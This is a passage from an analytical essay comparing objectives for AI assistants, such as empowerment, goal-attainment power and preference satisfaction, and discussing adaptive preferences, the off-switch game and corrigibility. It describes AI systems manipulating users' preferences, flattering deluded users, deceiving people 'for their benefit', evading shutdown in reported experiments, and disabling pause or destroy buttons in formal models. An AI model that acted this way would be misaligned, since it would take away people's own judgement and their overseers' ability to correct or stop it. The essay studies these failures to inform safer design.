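$$I = \log_2\big(k\,C^{\zeta}\big) = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 e^{\beta} - \zeta \log_2\big(e^{\beta} + k - 1\big)$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is the weight on reliability, which Heitzig and Potham set to 2. Another item increases $\log_2 k$, but it also gives her one more way to go wrong. The two effects balance when the slope of the formula is zero:

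$$\frac{1}{k} = \frac{\zeta}{e^{\beta} + k - 1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k^{*} = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, this gives $7.39 - 1 = 6.39$. Six items score very slightly higher than seven.

| Items on the menu | Chance she gets the one she wants | Goal-attainment power (bits) | Channel capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 1 |
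| 6 | 0.60 | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 0.07 | −1.05 | 6.64 |

Channel capacity has no such peak. As long as each of her $k$ actions leads to a different outcome, the capacity is $\log_2 k$ no matter how often she picks the wrong item, so an assistant that maximized it would always add another item.

The figure of six depends on the assumed values of $\beta$ and $\zeta$, so it should not be taken as a finding about people. The best menu has two items if $\beta$ is 1 and about 54 if $\beta$ is 4. The weight on reliability, $\zeta$, matters just as much. With $\zeta = 1.5$, the best menu for the same person has about 13 items, and with $\zeta = 1$ there is no limit, because the sum of her chances keeps rising even as each one falls. Heitzig and Potham's axioms do not fix $\zeta$, so the limit depends partly on how much weight the designers choose to give reliability.

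The calculation also assumes that every wrong item is equally tempting and equally useless, but someone who wanted the blue car would hardly mind picking the red one by mistake. And it applies only to a single flat list. Suppose an assistant has 36 items to offer the person in the table. If it shows them in one long list, she finds the item she wants 17 per cent of the time and has 0.13 bits of power. If it sorts them into six groups of six, and she picks the right group as reliably as she picks an item within it, she succeeds 36 per cent of the time and has 2.19 bits, ignoring the delay. To avoid overwhelming her, an assistant would often do better to organize her options than to remove them.

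### Weighting goals by their probability

The compromise that Heitzig and Potham suggest, in which the assistant learns which goals are likely, weights each term in the sum by the probability $p(g)$ that the person has that goal:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} p(g)\, C(s,g)^2$$

This weighting solves the problem of the stools once the assistant has learned something about her. In the doubtful version, the nine stools share the 0.70 probability that the kitchen had as a single place. The sum is 0.70 for FETCH and 0.81 for UNLOCK, so the assistant opens the doors. Dividing the kitchen more finely no longer increases its weight, because the probabilities still add up to the same total. Options that hardly anyone wants, including most dismal ones, also count for little.

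The assistant still needs a starting belief, though, before it learns anything. If it assigns equal probability to the nine stools, the study and the garden, FETCH scores $9/11 \approx 0.82$, and the assistant shuts her in the kitchen after all. General knowledge of how people behave would give it a more sensible starting belief, but that knowledge is already information about preferences.

The proposal therefore concedes a good deal to preference satisfaction. The assistant has to infer what a particular person wants, with the difficulties that involves, and in the confident version it takes her to the kitchen. If $\zeta$ were 1, the sum would be her chance of getting what she wants. The case for power now rests only on the extra weight on reliability and the designers' control over how fast the assistant learns and forgets. Heitzig and Potham think adjusting those rates could produce anything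 between a purely empowering agent and a pure assistant.

Designers who value unused options could go further and reserve part of the weight for goals she has shown no sign of having. Suppose half the weight follows the confident assistant's beliefs and half is spread evenly over the three rooms. The kitchen's weight is then 0.64, below the 0.81 for UNLOCK, so the assistant opens the doors even though it is 95 per cent sure she wants the kitchen. But designers must then decide again how to divide up the goals that share the reserved half. A designer who gives one share to the garden and none to the ninth stool is starting to list what people should be able to do.

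## When preferences adapt or the AI shapes them

Giving some weight to goals a person shows no sign of having makes most sense when she lacks them for some reason other than her own judgement. Suppose the woman in the hall has lived there for ten years with the study and garden doors locked, and has stopped thinking about the garden. An assistant that watches her will become almost certain that she wants to go to the kitchen, and it will be right. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person formed it by adjusting to few or bad options.

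### The argument from adaptive preferences

The political theorist Jon Elster took the title of his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* from the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If someone else eats the grapes, the fox loses nothing it wants. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if that society may have produced the wants. Sen and Nussbaum applied the point to poverty and to the position of women. Put together, their argument has five steps:

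1. People tend to stop wanting what they believe they cannot have.
2. This often happens without their choosing it, because it is painful to want the impossible.
3. A preference formed this way is weak evidence of what is good for the person.
4. A standard based on preference satisfaction gives it full weight anyway, so it rates some deprived lives as going well.
5. Judging those lives correctly therefore requires a standard that does not depend on what people currently want, such as a list of capabilities.

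Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. About 48 per cent of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although Sen regarded widows as the more deprived group.

Elster and Nussbaum disagree about what makes an adaptive preference suspect. Elster looks at how the preference formed. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, as a Stoic might, has not lost her autonomy, whereas the fox that decided the grapes were sour changed its mind without realizing it. Nussbaum looks more at what the person has given up. She would be concerned about a woman who no longer wants an education, because education is on her list of central capabilities, but not about a woman who no longer wants to be an opera singer.

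A preference theorist can reject the fourth step by appealing to informed preferences. The woman in the hall might want the garden again if she spent an afternoon there, and an assistant that satisfied her informed preferences would unlock the door. This reply handles many cases, but people come to like much of what they try, so her preference after the visit would also be an adaptation, this time to better options. Someone still has to decide whether an experience informs a preference or merely changes it.

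A more serious reply comes from people whose preferences others have dismissed as adaptive. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes points out that many disabled people say they are content with their lives. An observer who is sure that disability is bad for people will attribute this to adaptation, but then nothing a disabled person said could count against the observer's view. Sen's cheerful man who has trouble moving around may have thought about his life more carefully than the economist. Donald Bruckner, in a 2009 defence of adaptive preferences, adds that sensible people fit their aims to their circumstances all the time. A violinist who will never play professionally but comes to love teaching has not made a mistake if she endorses the change on reflection.

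This reply shows that we cannot infer from contentment alone that someone's preference is distorted, but it does not justify withholding options from her. If her preference may be adaptive, that is a good reason to offer her another option, but not to override her if she refuses it. The reply matters most when options cost money, as when money is spent on a ramp for someone who would have preferred a piano.

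### When the AI changes what people want

In the cases that worried Sen and Nussbaum, people's preferences could change without anyone intending it, but a system rewarded for satisfying preferences has an incentive to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes how this could happen in the cooking game Overcooked. Suppose a player prefers delivering soups to putting onions in pots, but people come to enjoy whatever they do often. Each soup takes three onions but only one delivery. A robot rewarded for the player's enjoyment could block the plates until she switched to the onions. She would come to prefer that task, and would then have three times as many chances to do what she liked.

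Assistance games cannot represent this because the parameter that determines what a person wants never changes. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, let it change. In their model, $\theta_t$ is the person's cognitive state at step $t$, meaning everything inside her that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions. Those actions can alter her state, and each possible state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The same event can therefore get several scores, including some from states the person is not in.

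Their main example has two states. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he goes back. In his natural state, he gives each step without conspiracy content a score of 10 and each step with it −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 without it and 100 with it. Over three steps, the totals are:

| | Never show them | Always show them |
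|---|---|---|
| Judged throughout by natural Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Judged throughout by conspiracy-theorist Bob | −300 | 300 |
| Judged at each step by Bob as he then is | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

An AI that maximizes the last row over ten steps turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because that gives a total of 800, compared with 100 for leaving him alone. Over two steps it would leave him alone, because the totals would be 0 for changing him and 20 for not. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for settings with two possible reward functions and an irreversible switch between them. If the average reward after the switch is higher than the best available without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the switch.

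Short planning horizons are not safe either. Clickbait raises engagement today but later erodes readers' trust in the website, so only a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

Russell's broad definition includes Bob's preferences about being manipulated, but that does not help in this example. Natural Bob strongly objects to the change, but conspiracy-theorist Bob favours it just as strongly, so the AI still needs to know which of them to listen to.

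Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to that question.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards changing her |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Rewards changing her, even over one step |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Can lock them in |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | Can still favour harmful influence |
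| Constrained real-time reward | Her current ones, if the AI leaves their course unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, one step at a time | Less capable, and still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen by the designers | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Current systems resemble the first two. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks are closest to real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Standard RLHF is closer to final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, and by then it may have flattered or misled them.

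An AI that optimizes for initial reward can stop people from changing and make them miserable. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and pull him back if he drifts away. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that optimizes for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

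Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is the most cautious objective. The AI may change a person only if every version of her that could result rates the outcome at least as highly as the outcome of doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, the AI picks one that no other policy improves on for every version. In Bob's case, inaction is the only policy that meets the condition.

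They conclude that all eight objectives either risk harmful influence or are too cautious to be useful. Their examples, which have a few states and invented numbers, prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would.

In a second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, but many people would say that the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No formula that uses only the rewards can give both answers. Elster and Nussbaum had the same difficulty, since the strength of a preference does not show whether it is a suspect adaptation or an improvement.

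### Evidence from Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Transcripts seldom show what someone really values, so the study mostly measures *potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes.

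| Kind of potential | What happens | Most common mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI encourages false or unfounded beliefs | Flattering agreement |
| Value-judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | Verdicts on other people's character |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions to the AI | Complete scripts, such as a message to a partner |

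A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

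In the worst cases, the AI confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. The users usually brought these beliefs to the conversation and built on each confirmation.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for harm that had already occurred, and found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent messages the AI wrote and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to say so.

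The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were still above average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, partly because regret was one of those signs. So users gave lower ratings when they noticed that something had gone wrong, and people usually don't notice when they have come to believe something false.

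Flagged conversations also became more common over the period, especially from mid-2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was new models, a change in who left ratings, or users' growing willingness to discuss personal problems.

To test whether training would discourage such answers, they wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit them and generated 32 answers to each. A preference model, the kind of reward model used in RLHF, then picked the best. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Letting it choose from more answers barely changed how often it picked disempowering ones, even though better ones were often available. This result is milder than the user ratings would suggest, but it means that the preference model does not reliably discourage disempowering answers. The grader that classified the answers also sometimes treated similar ones differently.

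The study is limited as evidence about targets because it is observational and covers one company's service. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. High ratings may also reflect a settled wish to hand some decisions over. In addition, the study's definition of disempowerment does not depend on how many options a person has. Sharma and colleagues say that a prisoner can be empowered in their sense if she understands her situation and acts on her own values. Conversely, an assistant could give a user many more options and still disempower her by convincing her that her sister was spying on her. The results therefore count against training on quick approval, but they do not show that an AI should maximize the number of things people can do.

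### Do the other targets avoid manipulation?

Empowerment and goal-attainment power ignore what people want, so an AI pursuing either has no reason to make people's wants easier to satisfy. This is an advantage, but it does not rule out every kind of manipulation. In the doubtful version of the three-room example, suppose the assistant can first talk the woman into wanting only the kitchen, unsettle her until she wants each room equally often, or secretly swap the kitchen and study signs. The table gives the best score the assistant could then get from FETCH or UNLOCK.

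| | No manipulation | Wants only the kitchen | Wants each room equally | Signs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference satisfaction (her preferences at the time) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Effective empowerment (bits) | 0.71 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.71 |
| Goal-attainment power (bits) | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0 |

Preference satisfaction rewards the first manipulation, since the assistant can persuade her to want the kitchen and then take her there. Effective empowerment rewards the second because it is higher when a person's choices vary more, so an assistant can increase it by making a decided person indecisive. Ordinary empowerment is the same in every column. It neither rewards nor penalizes manipulation, because her choice of door still determines where she ends up even if she is wrong about where that is.

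Swapping the signs lowers the scores for preference satisfaction and goal-attainment power, because both depend on whether she gets where she wants to go. But goal-attainment power gives an AI a reason to deceive people when false beliefs would make them more capable. Heitzig and Potham expect, but have not proved, that their AI might mislead people about how others will behave. For example, suppose two farmers share a well that will run dry if both take as much as they like. If the AI falsely tells each that the other is watching the water level and will retaliate, both hold back, the well lasts, and both can do more with their land. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the AI's model predicts. They also say it is not clear that such deception is undesirable, since it would occur only where it raised people's total power,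 though many of the people deceived would disagree.

The penalties for closing off options depend on what the AI's model records. If it records only where the woman is and which doors are open, the AI incurs no penalty for changing her mind. If it also records her tastes, then both a lasting change in them and teaching her to read count as side effects, just as breaking a vase would.

The capability approach provides the most direct objection to manipulation. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes practical reason, which is the ability to form one's own idea of a good life. London and Heidari count deception as a wrong. However, someone still has to judge whether an AI has damaged a person's practical reason or merely given her a good argument.

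### Protecting agency directly

Mitelut and colleagues (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI could do lasting harm even if it were truthful, knew people's values perfectly and had no hidden aims. Work on alignment usually treats human intentions as a starting point, but intentions have causes, and a capable AI that interacts with people every day will be one of them. People's feeling of control evolved as a rough guide to their actual control, and they could lose control while still feeling that they had it.

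Mitelut and colleagues define agency as the ability to select future goals that serve one's well-being, without domination by others and with the means to pursue them. An AI would calculate the agency of each person its actions affected from the goals open to that person, and it would be penalized for any action that removed or weakened one of those goals. Designers could make the penalty large enough to forbid any loss. Mitelut and colleagues insist on calculating agency separately from reward, because an AI that treated agency as one value among many would gradually trade it for values that are easier to satisfy.

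They illustrate the danger with a simulation. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four actions whose values drift at random but which are equally rewarding in the long run. An AI recommends the best action at each step and slightly raises its value, with a nudge as little as 1/200 as strong as the random drift. Over 10,000 steps, the person ends up choosing only one action, and total reward rises well above what it would have been without the AI. The result is similar if the AI keeps using its initial estimate of the person's values. The simulation shows how small nudges in one direction can add up. But the researchers assumed that recommending an action makes it more valuable, so the simulation cannot show that real assistants would have this effect, let alone that the loss of agency is "guaranteed", as they claim.

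A commenter on their summary of the paper objected that wanting several good options is itself a human value, so an AI that learned human values properly would protect those options anyway. Mitelut and colleagues replied that values are too flexible to rely on, since an AI could also wear down the wish for options. This reply works well if the AI serves whatever preferences people have at the time. It is weaker if the AI gives lasting weight to their earlier wish to keep choosing, but such an AI again risks locking people in. The penalty has the same problem, because people also drop goals as they settle into a career or a marriage, and an AI that tried to prevent this would protect their options by getting in the way of their lives.

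### Limiting influence on preferences

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will influence what people want and propose to measure and limit the effect. Their framework has an AI improve its estimate of a person's well-being within several constraints. The central one compares her expected preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

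$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

Here $d$ measures distance, $B$ is a budget for total influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the gap at any one step. Suppose a reader would spend 60 per cent of her reading time on long articles under the baseline, and a recommendation system lowers this by five percentage points each week. The gap is 0.05 after one week, 0.10 after two and 0.15 after three, for a total of 0.30. If the budget is 0.30, the system would then have to stop influencing her reading and bring her back to the baseline.

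Because the formula compares averages, a system equally likely to push someone to either political extreme could leave her expected preferences unchanged and so use none of the budget.

Under the other constraints, an AI may not increase the expected factual error in beliefs that shape a user's preferences, which would rule out confirming imaginary plots. It should avoid setting her short-term wants against her deeper values, and should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. She should also endorse the result afterwards, but that test uses the preferences she ends up with, so conspiracy-theorist Bob would pass it. Kanwal and Tran offer the framework as a sketch, with no experiments, and leave the distances, budgets and baselines for others to choose.

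The choice of baseline matters most for adaptive preferences. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly if a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, because leaving her alone may harm her more than influencing her. Without the assistant, the woman who has spent ten years behind locked doors would still not want the garden. If the assistant unlocked the door and she went out and liked it, the change in her preferences would count against the assistant's budget.

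## When people choose to give up options or switch the AI off

An assistant that unlocks a garden door gives someone a new option, but many of the choices that matter most to people remove options. Someone who marries, takes religious vows or has a child usually knows she is giving up other lives she could have led. A patient who refuses treatment may give up all the options she has left.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues write that perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment, including by their own method, is that an assistant may hinder people who choose to give up options. They give the example of a couple with a child, who can go to far fewer places on holiday, "yet we do not want assistive agents to stymie families from having children".

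### The commitment objection

The objection has five steps:

1. The AI tries to keep a person's options, as it measures them, as wide as possible over some period.
2. Some choices that people value lower that measure for years, or permanently.
3. When someone is about to make such a choice, a capable AI can often delay it or make it harder.
4. Doing so keeps the measure higher than letting her go ahead.
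5. The AI therefore has a reason to obstruct her, and her wish to go ahead carries no weight in its target.

Suppose a couple can choose among 64 holidays each year, which gives them 6 bits of empowerment. With a small child, only 8 would be practical, which would give them 3 bits. This year they could also choose to have a child, so they have 65 options, or about 6.02 bits. An AI that quietly removed the option of having a child would lower their empowerment by 0.02 bits this year and keep it 3 bits higher in every year that a child would have limited their travel.

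The objection doesn't apply to an AI that satisfies preferences, because such an AI would help the couple have a child if they wanted one. The capability approach also largely avoids the objection, because Nussbaum's list protects reproductive choice regardless of how many holidays the couple could take.

### Four replies

A defender of empowerment can say that the AI should look further ahead, since children grow up and may help their parents in old age. Cannell adds, in the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, that most apparent sacrifices of power convert one kind of power into another, as when someone spends money on an evening with friends. These replies help when a commitment eventually opens more options than it closes, which varies from case to case. Cannell accepts that an AI empowering a few specific people "may seek to end reproduction", though he expects this to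 change as the AI serves a wider group.

Serving a wider group doesn't always help, however. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that gives most weight to whoever has least, so adding a person with little power lowers the total. At the setting used in the 2025 version, adding a baby with 2 bits of power to a family of two parents with 10 bits each lowers the total from 9 bits to about 2. Heitzig and Potham expect their approach to run into problems of population ethics, and this looks like one of them.

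Another reply is to count the commitment itself as an option. The holiday example already does this, and the option adds only 0.02 bits. Giving it more weight would require judging that having a child matters more than a sixty-fifth holiday, and the measure was meant to avoid such judgements.

Designers could instead penalize the AI only for options it closes itself. The AI would then have no reason to stop the couple, since it would not be penalized for their choice. But if they asked it to book an appointment at a fertility clinic, it would have a reason to refuse, because its help would contribute to the loss of options.

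The most promising reply is that the AI should make sure once that the couple know what they are choosing and that nobody is pressuring them, and then help with whatever they decide, as a good friend would. However, this requires the AI to stop maximizing their options once they have decided, so the reply adds a limit to the target rather than following from it.

### Self-binding and the wish to die

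Suppose a man with a gambling problem asks his assistant on Monday to block betting sites for a month, then on Friday demands that it lift the block. An AI that considers his options over the long term would keep the block, as he wanted on Monday. Cannell argues that restricting one's own access to an addictive drug can be empowering, because addiction takes away so much. But the same reasoning would justify blocking the sites even if he had never asked, so although it supports the right answer, it gives his request no weight.

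Counting commitments as options doesn't solve the problem either, because his option to bind himself on Monday conflicts with his option to free himself on Friday. Penalizing the AI for closing off options discourages it from setting the block at all. An AI that protects his choice and then obeys it needs a rule about which choice to obey. A sensible rule would let him decide on Monday how he could undo the block, for example by waiting two days or getting a friend's agreement. Preference satisfaction needs such a rule too, since his preferences on the two days conflict.

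The wish to die is a harder case. Stephen Zhao, commenting on Cannell's essay, argued that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and its consequences even if doing so reduces their empowerment. His milder examples are tourists on a deep-sea submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. Another commenter, JenniferRM, asked what the AI would do if she decided, after five hundred good years, that she had lived long enough. Cannell replied that an AI maximizing only her empowerment would never want her to give up.

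Cannell thought this counted in favour of empowerment. He imagined Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray gives him a brain tumour. Bob would have wanted someone to prevent the accident, and even afterwards would probably have chosen to reverse its effects if he could. Cannell concluded that any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide.

The argument is convincing for Bob, but it relies on what Bob would prefer, so preferences still decide the case. It also doesn't extend to a dying patient whose pain nobody can relieve and who has refused further treatment for months. The option measures cannot distinguish her from Bob, because death leaves both of them with zero options, and a longer horizon only increases the apparent loss. An assistant should treat the two differently. In a crisis like Bob's, it should try to keep him safe and get him human help. With the patient, it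 should make sure that she understands her choice and that it is her own, and then stop arguing. To do this, it has to judge her state of mind, and it cannot do that by counting her options.

### The off-switch game

Cannell also says that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, is useful only if the AI starts with the wrong objective. JenniferRM answered that people would still need corrigibility if she had to overpower the AI or bargain with it to get something she might validly want.

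Defenders of preference satisfaction have a formal argument that an AI can have an incentive to be corrigible. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot with a plan worth $U$ to a person. She knows $U$, but the robot does not. The robot can carry out the plan without asking, which is worth $U$, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell her the plan and wait for her to approve it or switch the robot off.

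If she is rational, she allows the plan when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of $\max(U,0)$. The better of the other two moves is worth $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$, so the robot's gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0) \;\ge\; 0$$

If the plan looks good on average, $\Delta$ is the expected harm she prevents by stopping it when it is bad. If the plan looks bad on average, $\Delta$ is the expected benefit of her letting it proceed when it is good. $\Delta$ is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

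Suppose an assistant is considering selling a woman's old car while she is away. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the sale is worth 10 to her and a 20 per cent chance that she loves the car and the sale is worth −20. Selling without asking is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$ on average. If the assistant asks first, she agrees only if the sale is good for her, so asking is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ on average. The gain of 4 is the expected harm she prevents by being able to refuse.

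The result depends on her decision being informative. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two moves, so the robot would have no reason to protect the switch.

### When deferring stops paying

In reality, the woman may misread the message or press the wrong button. The table shows how this changes the car example, assuming she makes the wrong decision equally often in either case. The second row is for an assistant that is 99 per cent sure she would welcome the sale.

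| Assistant's confidence | Sell without asking | Ask, no errors | Ask, 10% errors | Ask, 40% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 99 per cent | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 5.9 |

The less confident assistant should ask the woman unless she errs more than a third of the time. The more confident one should stop asking once her error rate passes about 2 per cent. If it is overconfident and the true chance is 80 per cent, it will sell the car without asking, for an average benefit of 4. Asking her would have given 6.8 if she errs a tenth of the time. Her veto therefore matters most when the AI is confident and wrong, which is also when the AI has the least reason to wait for her answer.

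Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of a person's preferences will defer to her only if she never errs. They don't think a robot should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a later result that an AI with a good model of an imperfect person can serve her better by not obeying every order. But an AI that wrongly judges an adult to be as unreliable as a toddler will disobey her for the same reason.

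The argument has other limits. *The Veto Variable* notes that if the AI can learn the same thing another way, it may prefer to disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a proof that private information can lead even an aligned AI to resist shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result assumes an AI already trying to satisfy the person's preferences, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

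Designers can also protect the off switch directly. AUP did this in its gridworld by penalizing gains in the AI's own abilities. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a similar penalty in a small set of utilities meant to guarantee corrigibility.

Tests of language models provide little evidence about which target is safer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned that requesting the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all since superseded, got around the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 per cent or less for the OpenAI models but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When other researchers told three leading models how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. The experiment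 did not test any of the targets compared here, because the models had been told to finish a task.

### Asking for confirmation and making commitments

Heitzig and Potham's AI has reason to check with a person because mistakes make her less able to reach her goals. It cannot defer for the reason given by the off-switch game, since it does not try to learn what she wants.

In their example, she wants the AI to do either A or B. Each time she speaks, she names the wrong one with probability $\epsilon$. The AI commits to acting once she has given the same answer $k$ times in a row, and if she contradicts herself, they start again. Each answer takes one step, and $\gamma$ discounts the delay. Her capability for either goal is

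$$C_k = \frac{\gamma^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\big)}$$

The numerator is the discounted chance that she gives the right answer every time. The denominator accounts for the rounds in which she contradicts herself and has to start again. With a 10 per cent error rate and $\gamma = 0.99$, the results are:

| Answers required | Her capability for either goal | Goal-attainment power (bits) |
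|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.82 |

The best number of answers here is two, an order and one confirmation. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version described the AI as asking back twice, but in the later proof it asks back only once. The best number rises from one at a 1 per cent error rate to three at 30 per cent, but it is back to one at 49 per cent because the person's confirmations are then hardly better than coin tosses.

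The calculation assumes the AI cares only about her power just before she gives the order. If it also cares about her later power and the action is irreversible, it has a further reason to delay, since obeying ends her chance to change her mind. Heitzig and Potham expect it to obey eventually, because otherwise she could not reach that goal. In the proof, it obeys because it has already committed to doing so. Without a binding commitment, the objection about the couple and their child could apply again when she gives the order.

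They also prove that a fully maximizing AI has reason to make such commitments to a perfectly rational person, because she can plan better when she knows how it will react. Suppose the assistant has two unmarked buttons, one that takes her to the kitchen and one that takes her to the study. She has to guess, so her capability for each room is 0.5 and her power is −1 bit. Labelling the buttons raises her power to 1 bit. Her empowerment is 1 bit with or without labels, because it doesn't depend on what she believes.

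### Pause and destroy buttons

Heitzig and Potham then give the AI a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. A working button adds a bit to her power because it gives her another choice. But while the AI is off, her power in the rest of her life falls from $y$ to $x$. If $p$ is the chance at each step that she will have it paused, and $\gamma$ is now the AI's own discount factor, it keeps the pause button working roughly when

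$$p\,\gamma\,(y-x) < 1$$

The left side is approximately the power she can expect to lose through pauses, and the right side is the one bit she gains from having the button. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and help worth 10 bits, the AI leaves the button working if $p$ is below about a tenth. If the AI were destroyed, she would lose those 10 bits permanently, so it leaves the destroy button working only if the chance that she will press it is below about one in a thousand per step. For most settings, the AI therefore allows a pause but prevents its own destruction.

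The difference $y-x$ measures how indispensable the AI has become. If its help becomes worth 50 bits, the AI will disable the pause button unless $p$ is below about 2 per cent. The difference can also grow because people lose the skills they need to manage without the AI. In both cases, greater dependence makes the AI harder to switch off.

This model also leaves out the main idea of the off-switch game. The AI treats $p$ as a fixed number, so it learns nothing from a press about whether it is helping. If it overestimates how much it empowers people, it may disable the button when they have good reason to use it.

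Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might stop working at any time, or even turn against human power. It would then have a reason to teach people to manage without it, which would raise $x$ and mean that people would lose less if it were paused. They also warn that the AI could gain more power than the people it serves without seeking it. For example, it might share all its research findings, but people might not understand some of them well enough to use them.

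### Soft maximization

Heitzig and Potham do not want the AI to fully maximize their measure of power, because it will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. Maximizing it fully would risk the harm that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell trace to incomplete objectives. Instead, the AI chooses each action with probability proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q_r}$, where $Q_r$ is the action's long-term score in bits and $\beta_r$ sets how strongly the AI favours better scores.

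With two actions and $\beta_r = 5$, the AI picks the one that scores 0.1 bits lower about 41 per cent of the time. It picks the lower-scoring action 3 per cent of the time if the difference is 1 bit, and practically never if it is 10 bits. This makes it less likely to exploit small differences in score that may come from errors in its model.

But soft maximization does not help the AI identify which of its estimates are wrong. If a mistake in the model makes a harmful action look 10 bits better than the alternative, the AI will still choose it. Small risks also accumulate. If the AI has a 3 per cent chance of taking an irreversible action at each step, it has about a 95 per cent chance of taking it at least once in a hundred steps.

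The proof about the two buttons assumes that the AI fully maximizes, so it does not cover soft maximizers. A soft maximizer would sometimes leave the destroy button working even when it calculated that disabling the button was better, but it would also sometimes disable a pause button when it calculated that keeping it was better. To guarantee that people can always pause the AI, designers would have to make the pause button a fixed constraint instead of letting the AI weigh it against everything else.

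## When one person's options cost another's

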